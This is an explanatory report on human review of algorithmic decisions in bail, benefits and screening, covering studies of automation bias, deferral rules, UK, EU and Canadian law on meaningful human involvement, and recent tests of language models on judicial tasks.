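Medical researchers have tried to prevent hasty diagnoses with "cognitive forcing functions", such as checklists, which interrupt a decision to make someone think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

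Together, these designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, but they did not eliminate the problem. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, so an office that adopted such a design might help those employees most, and its staff might all dislike using it.

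Green and Chen's remaining experiment is a more direct test, because it compared several remedies on the same cases. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had nearly 1,900 online workers predict risk for defendants or loan applicants. To compare the remedies, they calculated how much of the gap between people alone and the algorithm alone each one closed:

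share of gap closed = (people with the remedy − people alone) / (algorithm alone − people alone)

| What participants saw | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score with the case | 46% | 68% |
| The case first, then the score after their own prediction | 60% | 82% |
| The score with the case, then the true outcome after each prediction | 1% | 33% |

Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best in both settings. Adding explanations to the score gave no significant improvement, and prefilling the score as participants' answer did no better than simply showing it. Predicting first also seems to have taught participants something, since their initial predictions, made before they saw the score for that case, were better than those of people who never saw any scores.

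Judging first also reduced the racial gap. Participants who simply saw the score went above it by 2.3 percentage points more for black defendants than for white defendants, but the difference was only 0.6 points among those who judged first. The racial gap in the score's influence also shrank by about 80%, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers measured influence differently for people who judged first, comparing their final answers with their own first answers instead of with the average answer of people who had no score.

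Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's advice protects people from deferring too much, so it suits an office where staff accept nearly all of that advice. It may do little where staff already explain away scores they disagree with, as the teams in Douglas County did.

### Training and feedback

Showing people the outcome of each case did worst in Green and Chen's comparison, even though it is a standard recommendation. This appears to be because a case has only two possible outcomes. After learning that a defendant rated at 40% was not arrested, many participants concluded that the right answer had been 0% and began to predict 0% or 100%. In the bail experiment, 43% of first predictions matched the score, compared with about 26% of later ones.

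Berger and colleagues' results suggested the opposite, but they came from comparing separate studies, while Green and Chen assigned feedback at random. The tasks also differed. People can learn clearly from being told whether they identified a bird correctly, but a single arrest is weak evidence of whether 40% was a good estimate. Officials who estimate risks would probably learn more from totals, for example that 19 of the last 50 people they rated at 40% were arrested, though that kind of feedback still needs to be tested.

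General training has also had poor results. In the trial that Sánchez described, doctors still followed wrong advice after training in how AI works. Practice on real cases may help more, since people in Green and Chen's experiment improved by comparing their own predictions with the score's. A public body could cheaply have new officials practise on old files before giving them live cases.

### Limiting who can override, and why

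A stronger remedy is to allow overrides only from people whose past overrides have a good record. Angelova and colleagues' finding that about one bail judge in ten beat the algorithm, while most did worse, strongly supports this. But those judges are hard to identify. Suppose a court lets a judge keep overriding if at least 60% of 40 past overrides were right. If 100 judges decided their overrides by tossing a coin, about 13 would pass. The court also couldn't fully count the right overrides, because it can't observe what detained people would have done if released.

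Limiting the reasons for an override may be easier. The skilled judges in Angelova's study gained something from facts outside the court record, so a court could require anyone who overrides the score to name a relevant fact that it leaves out. Daniel's hospital stay would qualify, but a long list of previous arrests would not, because the score already includes them. This rule would discourage the double counting that Green and Chen observed. But any extra step may also discourage good overrides, as the need for a supervisor's approval perhaps did in Allegheny County.

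A court could also limit the size of an override. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. A little control may therefore be enough to keep officials from abandoning a tool. If Daniel's judge could change any score by up to ten points, the judge could lower Daniel's from 45 to 35, below the threshold of 40. Those participants were forecasting for money, however, and a judge who is sure that a defendant is dangerous may resent a ten-point limit much more.

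### Deferral

The remedies above still have a person decide every case with a score to hand. Deferral instead gives each case to whichever of the two should do less harm. A case goes to the person when:

person's expected loss + cost of the person's time < algorithm's expected loss

"Loss" means the harm done by mistakes, and "expected" means the average over cases with the same recorded facts. If the person knows things that the records leave out, and that knowledge improves their decisions, their average loss will be lower. All three quantities must be in the same units. The 40% threshold in Daniel's town implies that if a needless detention counts as 1 unit of loss, a wrong release counts as 1.5. Suppose the town also decides that a judge's time on one case is worth 0.05 units.

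If the score is accurate, we can calculate the algorithm's expected loss from it. If the court released 100 people who score 45, police would arrest 45 of them. The algorithm detains all 100, so it needlessly detains 55, for a loss of 55. Suppose that the judge, deciding the same 100 cases without seeing the score, wrongly releases 15 people and needlessly detains 15. The judge's loss is 15 × 1.5 + 15 = 37.5, and the time spent on the 100 cases adds 5. The total of 42.5 is less than 55, so the judge should decide these cases.

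The table applies the same calculation to 100 defendants at each of four scores.

| Score | Algorithm's decision | Algorithm's loss | Judge's mistakes | Judge's loss | Judge's loss plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release | 15 | 7 wrong releases, 6 needless detentions | 16.5 | 21.5 | Algorithm |
| 25 | Release | 37.5 | 12 wrong releases, 16 needless detentions | 34 | 39 | Algorithm |
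| 45 | Detain | 55 | 15 wrong releases, 15 needless detentions | 37.5 | 42.5 | Judge |
| 80 | Detain | 20 | 8 wrong releases, 12 needless detentions | 24 | 29 | Algorithm |

Over all 400 defendants, the algorithm alone would cause a loss of 127.5, and the judge alone 132, including time. Deferral reduces the total to 115. This reduction doesn't depend on the judge using scores better, because the judge never sees one.

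At a score of 25, the judge makes slightly better decisions than the algorithm, but not by enough to justify the time. A town that valued the judge's time at 0.03 units per case would send those cases to the judge too. The value a town places on an official's time can therefore determine whether a human considers someone's case at all.

As a shortcut, many systems send people the cases the algorithm is least certain about. This gives the right answer in the example only because the judge is good at those cases. A case that is hard for an algorithm may be just as hard for a person. If the judge had wrongly released 25 of the people who scored 45 and needlessly detained 20, the judge's loss would be 57.5, worse than the algorithm's 55 even before counting time. The full rule can also include a third option, letting the person decide while seeing the score, though Agarwal and colleagues calculated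 that this was seldom the best choice for radiologists.

### The data a deferral rule needs

A town that wants to use this rule needs an accurate score and a figure for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which elected officials may not want to state in public. It also needs to know how well its judges decide each kind of case without the score. Most public bodies can't learn this once they introduce a tool, because everyone then sees the score. They can still learn it by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as the trial in Dane County did.

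Even then, the samples have to be large. If a judge's true error rate at some score is 30%, an estimate from 100 cases with known outcomes could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low. A court with ten judges and four score bands would need 4,000 such cases to measure each judge's error rate in each band even that roughly. It would also have to repeat the measurement from time to time, because once the algorithm takes the easy cases, judges see only difficult ones and may decide them differently than they did when the cases were mixed.

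Missing outcomes matter too, but only in some score bands. At a score of 45, the judge in the example detains 45 people, and nobody learns how many of them would have been arrested if released. The algorithm would detain the same 45, so any needless detentions among them add equally to both losses and don't affect the comparison. The comparison depends only on the 55 people the judge released, whose records the town can check. Of those, 15 were arrested, a loss of 22.5, whereas the algorithm would have needlessly detained the other 40. The town can therefore be confident that the judge does better at this score.

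At a score of 25, the algorithm would release everyone, including 29 people whom the judge detained. Under the rule, who should decide these cases depends on how those 29 would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. The algorithm should decide if at least 16 of them would have stayed out of trouble, and otherwise the judge should. Courts therefore know least about the cases where the algorithm is more lenient than the judge, which are also the cases where a reform meant to reduce jailing would make the most difference.

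Breast screening has less of this problem, because further tests show which recalled women have cancer. A court would have to release some of the 29 people in the example to learn as much about them.

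## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

In the UK and the EU, the law may treat a decision as automated unless the person paired with the algorithm has a real influence on the outcome. Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when the effects on someone's life are serious. None of these rules requires proof that the person improves the decisions.

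Suppose an officer named Ruth works in a national benefits office. An algorithm reads each claim for disability benefit, including the medical evidence, and recommends an award or a refusal. Ruth can change any recommendation, but she accepts 98% of them. She decides 200 claims a day and spends about two minutes on each.

### Article 22 and the token human

When the CDEI wrote its review, the main rule was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in 2018 and that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had legal effects or affected them in a similarly significant way. An organisation could still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consented, if it was necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorised it. The person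 could then usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

Article 22 applied only to decisions that were "solely" automated. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that a decision is solely automated only if no human is involved in the process. Read literally, that would put all of Ruth's claims outside Article 22, because she clicks a button on each one. Her claimants would have fewer rights than if the office had no reviewer, and any public body could avoid the rule by paying someone to click.

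Regulators rejected the literal reading. European data protection authorities advised that an organisation could not escape Article 22 by inventing a human role, and that a reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's similar view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. On that view, Ruth's 98% does not by itself make her decisions solely automated, but her office would need evidence that she thinks about the claims.

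The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override. A social worker with full authority to override a score could still fail this condition, given the fear of blame that councils described to the CDEI.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case in 2023, in which the algorithm and the human belonged to different organisations. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

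The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had not made the decision, and the bank did not know how the score worked. Dutch parents faced a similar problem when the officials who checked their childcare claims could not see why the model had flagged them.

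If a private company supplied the algorithm that Ruth uses, the company's recommendation would probably count as the automated decision under the Court's reasoning. If her office runs its own algorithm, there is no second organisation, but a court could still ask how heavily she relies on it.

Ruth's rate of agreement with the algorithm is a poor answer to that question, because it doesn't show how often she reverses a refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Suppose Ruth's algorithm recommends 900 awards and 100 refusals in every 1,000 claims, and she overrides 20 of these recommendations, so that she agrees with it 98% of the time. If she turns 20 refusals into awards, she reverses a fifth of the refusals, and a claimant whom the algorithm rejects has a real chance of an award. If the 20 she overrides are all awards,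 all 100 refusals stand.

The judgment came after the UK had left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account.

### The UK's new test

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

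Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as someone's health, reliability or behaviour, and it includes every risk score.

An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data but no longer needs to fit one of the three old exceptions.

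The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM means automated decision-making) distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review an automated decision. If the involvement is meaningful, the four safeguards don't apply, so Ruth's office owes them to claimants only if her involvement isn't meaningful. Without the safeguards, claimants would still have whatever appeal rights benefits law gives them, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London councils, points out that other data protection and public-sector rules may require human review even when these articles don't.

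The old ban largely survives for special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision that uses such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

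Ruth's algorithm reads medical evidence, so her office would need one of these justifications if her review didn't count. It might well have one, because the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many national benefit decisions. Without such a law, an office whose review didn't count would be acting unlawfully on every claim. The list of sensitive data also leaves out facts that matter for public decisions, including age, income and criminal records. It covers ethnic origin but not nationality as such, and nationality raised parents' scores in the Dutch childcare scandal.

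### What counts as meaningful

Parliament left the word "meaningful" undefined, so organisations rely on the regulator's interpretation. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO asks for a reviewer who

- assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- is able to influence the outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
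- takes account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer should check every decision, not just a sample, because decisions that nobody checks don't meet the requirement for human involvement. Designing the system or entering data for it to process doesn't count. Polish job centre clerks, for example, could not have met the requirement just by entering answers from an interview, though their power to change the resulting profile might have met it if they had used it more often.

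Ruth sees each claim before her office acts on it, and she has the authority to change the result. However, it is unclear whether she takes account of the evidence. Two minutes may be enough for a two-page form, but nobody can weigh 30 pages of medical records in that time.

Ruth could be an excellent reviewer even though she agrees with the algorithm on 98% of claims. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 25 of 1,000 claims, and 18 of her 20 overrides are right. She corrects 18 mistakes and introduces two, leaving nine. But if the algorithm is wrong in 150 claims, her 20 overrides can correct at most 20 of them, so she misses at least 130.

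Ruth's office could test whether she rarely disagrees with the algorithm because it is rarely wrong or because she approves its recommendations without checking them. It could slip 50 old claims with deliberately wrong recommendations into her queue. Catching 40 would suggest the first explanation, and catching only one would suggest the second. The ICO's draft requires a record of how the person was involved, and these results would be better evidence than a log showing that Ruth opened each file.

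Token review seems common, at least among employers. The ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. The ICO has not published a comparable study of benefits offices or police forces.

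### Which decision did the person make?

An organisation can also put a conscientious reviewer at the wrong stage of the process. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the decision can easily misjudge whether a person took part in it. The draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence what an organisation does or engage someone's rights.

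The Department for Work and Pensions' fraud model affects who has to wait for an advance on Universal Credit. For someone with no money for food, the wait may itself be a significant effect. If nobody reviews the model's flag before the delay begins, the department could be making two decisions, one to delay the payment and one on whether to pay, with a human involved only in the second. The ICO has not ruled on this.

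In the Swedish breast screening trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, which looks like meaningful human involvement. A programme that let an algorithm clear scans alone would probably be making solely automated decisions with health data, so in the UK it would need consent or a legal justification, however accurate the algorithm was.

The ICO's interpretation is not yet final. It published a draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. The previous version remains available until the ICO finishes, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO had hoped to publish the final text in the summer, but it still called its guidance forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising from 13 November 2026.

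Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance.

### Police and intelligence services

The Data Protection Act 2018 sets similar rules for police forces, and the 2025 Act rewrote these too. They define a solely automated decision in the same way but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. Previously, a force could fully automate such a decision only if a law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, and a force can also automate those with the person's explicit consent. A score like the one in Daniel's town uses arrests, missed court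 dates and age, none of which is sensitive data, so the restriction would not apply.

A force can also withhold all four safeguards for certain reasons, for example if telling a suspect would damage an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Because the suspect may never learn of the original decision, the officer who reconsiders it may have to find any mistake without the suspect's help, usually from the same records that the algorithm used.

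The test for the intelligence services is much looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Ruth would pass this test even if she never read a file, because she only needs the opportunity to influence the decision.

### A ban or a right to complain

The government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation and efficiency, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Supporters can also cite the speed of automated decisions and the consistency that the CDEI valued. Ruth's office provides a stronger argument for the change. Under the old law, an office that qualified for no exception needed someone like Ruth to make its automation lawful. Now it can automate many decisions openly and pay her to review contested claims,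 perhaps with an hour for each.

Critics doubt that the old law was much of an obstacle. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* argues that businesses often lobbied against it without realising that automated decisions were legal and needed human oversight only in some circumstances. While the bill was before Parliament, civil liberties groups such as Big Brother Watch made the more serious objection that a right to contest, unlike a ban, protects only those who use it.

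Robodebt supports the critics, because Australians who wanted to dispute a debt had to find the old payslips themselves. The ICO accepts that people in financial difficulty and people with certain disabilities may be less able to challenge a decision, and benefit claimants are often in these groups. The old ban would not have helped them much if the office had hired a token reviewer. The critics still have the better case on benefits, because a wrong refusal harms claimants while they are working out how to complain.

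Critics also worry about Article 22D, which allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use it to decide whether reviews as brief as Ruth's are sufficient.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use in benefits, law enforcement and the courts. These duties cover tools that advise a person as well as tools that decide alone, so having a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system.

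Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

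The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, and the Act doesn't require a more promising one, which is for the overseer to judge a case before seeing the score. Article 14 also doesn't mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence. Ben Green has argued that oversight rules of this kind give governments false reassurance about the tools they adopt.

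Ruth's office could comply with much of Article 14 by giving her a manual, a training session on automation bias and an override button. Article 26 would be harder to comply with, because it requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If management expects 200 claims a day, Ruth can argue that she lacks the support to do the job.

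Under the EU AI Act, two people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it (*EU AI Act human oversight*). The Act makes exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check may add little, because two officers comparing the same pair of blurred photographs may well make the same mistake.

None of this binds Ruth's office yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as law enforcement and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up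 national authorities.

Systems already in use before those dates generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030. Until then, a European benefits office's main obligation towards Ruth's claimants comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies in the EU.

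### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. This also avoids the argument over what "solely" means.

Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about the system and its possible effects on people's rights, health and finances, including how long the effects would last. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and Level IV covers those with very severe and permanent effects. The system may decide without a person at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Other duties, such as explaining decisions and having experts review the system, also become stricter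 as the level rises.

Each level spans about a quarter of the possible score, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards lowers its impact score by 15%. This deduction would take a system from 58%, which is Level III, to about 49%, which is Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Good safeguards may justify that change, but the department assesses those safeguards itself.

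A tool for disability benefit could plausibly be classed at Level II or Level III. At Level II, Ruth's office could let the algorithm decide alone, though it would still owe claimants notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. At Level III, a human would have to make the final decision. Ruth does so, at least formally, and the rule sets no minimum time she must spend on it. But claimants keep their other protections however little she does, so a token reviewer harms them less than under Article 22, where her presence could remove their rights.

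The Canadian scale measures how much harm a wrong decision would do, not whether a person would prevent it. An official may know something useful that is missing from the records in a minor case but have nothing to add in a serious one. Even if a department found that its officers were making a Level III system less accurate, it would have to leave the final decision to them.

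## Is a person owed a human decision when an algorithm is more accurate?

A person is owed a human who will listen to them, can change the result and is accountable for it, but that human need not make the first decision in every case. Several good reasons for wanting a human have nothing to do with accuracy, but a hurried official who signs off on an algorithm's score satisfies none of them. That official may even do harm by taking the blame for a bad tool or making it look safe.

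### What a human decision costs

If the north of Daniel's town hears 1,000 bail cases a year and the judge decides them all, the judge will needlessly jail 130 more people than the algorithm would and wrongly release 40 fewer. Unless the town considers a wrong release far worse than a needless detention, the judge does more harm. Someone who spends months in jail as one of those 130 can fairly ask what the town gained by leaving the decision to the judge.

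In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Huq tested four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider harm to society. Huq found that none of them justified a human decision in every case, and proposed instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this more simply as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

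Huq gives an example of how preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

Huq's argument covers decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as welfare, bail and sentencing. It leaves out many of the questions that courts settle at trial. It also depends on the algorithm being more accurate, which the experiment in Dane County did not show. But when the algorithm is more accurate, anyone who insists on a human decision needs a reason that outweighs the extra mistakes.

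### Judging Daniel and not people like Daniel

The CDEI accepted that an algorithm may treat people unfairly by ignoring their circumstances or taking away their agency, but its review did not directly focus on that kind of unfairness. Reuben Binns, one of its three independent advisers, later did in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). Arguments for human judgement often assume that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can serve it in any meaningful way.

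A model can't judge someone as an individual because it can only generalise. A defendant's risk score describes earlier defendants with similar records, and adding more facts would only put the defendant in a smaller group. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly objects that predictive algorithms draw their authority from whole populations, whereas the law has traditionally looked closely at the individual.

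A judge who predicts Daniel's behaviour also has to generalise. Nobody can observe what he will do next month, so the judge relies on other defendants, on experience and perhaps on a hunch about young men accused of burglary. If it is wrong to jail Daniel because of what people like him have done, it is also wrong when a judge does it, which is an argument against jailing anyone on a prediction. Binns's point is stronger when the question is what someone did and deserves, since a court can answer that from evidence about the person.

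Attention to particulars also produces inconsistency. Two judges who each look carefully at the same defendant may notice different things. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. Some of it comes from influences that nobody would defend. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites experiments in which irrelevant numbers, including the result of rigged dice, shifted the sentences people chose. A defendant does not receive more individual justice by getting a harsher judge rather than a lenient one.

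After these replies, Daniel still has a narrower right to have someone consider a fact that the designers never planned for, like his stay in hospital. A court could respect that right by asking every defendant what the score leaves out and giving a human decision-maker the power to act on the answer.

### The chance to be heard

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious official took her word seriously enough to check.

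*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) traces the idea of a fair hearing to the old legal maxim that a decision-maker must hear the other side. Hearings used to be valued partly because they led to better answers, and lawyers now mostly treat a hearing as something each party is owed. Either way, a fair hearing requires a decision-maker who might change their mind. A judge who has already decided can't give one, and neither can a judge who agrees with whichever advocate is the most skilful.

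Ruth, the benefits officer, has two minutes for each of her 200 claims a day, so claimants get a human decision but no real chance to persuade her. Huq suggests that arguments about a right to a human decision are really about when a person gets involved, since people take part in designing and running every algorithm. Suppose Ruth's office let the algorithm decide all 200 claims, and it refused 20. Ruth could spend her 400 minutes phoning those 20 people, with 20 minutes for each. They would get a much better hearing than they do now, and they would not have to complain to get it.

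This would not work for Daniel, who could lose his job while he waited in jail for someone to hear him. The more immediate harm a decision does, and the harder that harm is to undo, the stronger the case for a hearing beforehand. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. It presents this right as a supplement to rules that check systems in advance, because a system that passes its checks can still be wrong about one person.

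### Mercy

Officials sometimes show leniency, as when a police officer lets a frightened teenager off with a warning or a judge spares a mother of young children from prison. No database records whether such a decision was correct, so an algorithm can't be "more accurate" at making it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) say that the argument that machines must be better because people are so flawed overlooks the emotional and moral side of judging another person.

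*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared a language model with human judges. Earlier researchers had given 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges.

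This result is awkward for defenders of mercy. A defendant's likeable character has little to do with whether a lower court made a legal error, so the judges' sympathy was arguably a mistake. People capable of mercy can also be swayed by things that should not matter. In Kentucky, judges showed less mercy to black defendants than to white defendants with the same moderate risk.

A town can write some mercy into its rules, for example by never detaining first offenders under 18 for theft. Everyone who qualifies then gets it, whoever the judge is. But rules can't cover hardship that nobody foresaw. A town that wants mercy in those cases has to trust a person to grant it and keep track of who receives it.

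### Who answers for a mistake

Daniel can question a judge, appeal against the ruling and complain about the judge's conduct, but he can't do any of this with a score. The CDEI said that leaders stay accountable for their organisation's decisions whether an algorithm or a team of people makes them, but a named official is much easier for a member of the public to find.

A named official may be blamed for a mistake they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) borrows the term "crumple zone" from car design, where it means the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built it.

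Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. Investigators later described deeper causes, including poor control room design, and it emerged that managers had ignored trouble with the filters that started the accident.

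The operators made serious mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. Her cases are industrial and transport accidents, so applying her argument to a welfare office is an inference, though it fits the fear of blame that British councils described to the CDEI.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could unintentionally make human referees a crumple zone, taking the blame for an algorithm's mistakes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state planned a tool that would read the hearing transcript and evidence and draft a recommended ruling for a referee to sign, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would revise the draft, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it means that disagreeing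 triggers an inquiry while agreeing takes only five minutes. The referee's name would still be on the ruling if it turned out to be wrong.

An official can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to make a different one. Otherwise, whoever bought the tool and set the workload should answer for it.

### How a human reviewer can make a bad tool acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, as his own experiments with Yiling Chen suggested. The promise of human oversight therefore gives false assurance, which makes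 it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools.

The second flaw is more serious because it lets an agency defend a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without having to show that the tool works. Detroit's police chief said in 2020 that facial recognition used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time, but the department kept using it with human review. When Austria's employment service defended an algorithm that rated jobseekers' prospects, it said that its counsellors had the final say. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions defends its fraud model in a similar way.

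Robodebt showed that a bad tool is worse without a reviewer than with one, so none of this means that removing the reviewers would help. Green argues that agencies should make the comparison earlier, when they are deciding whether to use a tool at all.

He therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. The agency first has to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. It then has to put that justification to the public and get democratic approval before adopting the tool. If Ruth's office wanted to rely on her review, for example, it would need to show that officers with two minutes per claim catch wrong recommendations. A test with planted errors would probably show that they miss too many for the plan to go ahead.

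An agency can gather evidence about a tool before relying on it, as Amsterdam did in its trial of Smart Check. Without that evidence, a promise that investigators would review every flag might have been enough to keep the model.

Other objections to Green's procedure are harder to meet. It puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and none on the officials it might replace, though their decisions may be worse. People go on suffering the old system's mistakes while an agency gathers evidence and waits for approval. Small councils may lack the money and staff for the review, so they would have to go without tools or turn to software that falls outside the definition of an algorithm. Public approval is also a poor test of quality. Pressure from residents ended Flint's use of its pipe tool, and they might have voted against it at the start.

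Green's critics could ask for the same evidence about current practice, so that the public can choose between two options that have both been measured. That would answer the complaint about the burden of proof and show how little most agencies know about how accurate their own staff are. It would not reduce delay, and an agency might reasonably want a lighter review for tools that only offer help and can't lead to a penalty.

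### Did the CDEI only describe the tools of 2020?

The CDEI doubted that automated decisions could fully replace human judgement in policing or social services, partly because of the tools available at the time. Most of them added up a fixed set of facts and could not take account of a lawyer's explanation or a teacher's letter. A language model can read both. If Daniel's lawyer sent the court a hospital letter, a current model would easily identify why it mattered.

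Language models have improved quickly at legal work, and the three tested in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a study published in late 2025, are now out of date. They attempted the exam for joining Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. The examiners worried that the models' polished writing could fool inexperienced lawyers.

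*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives, one that applied the statute without regard to circumstances and one that relied on legal grounds the record did not support. The researchers checked which version each model's outcome was closest to. In 128 test cases, four commercial models came closest to the real judgment between 84% and 94% of the time. The best of them, GPT-5.6, chose exactly the same sentence as the court in 85% of cases.

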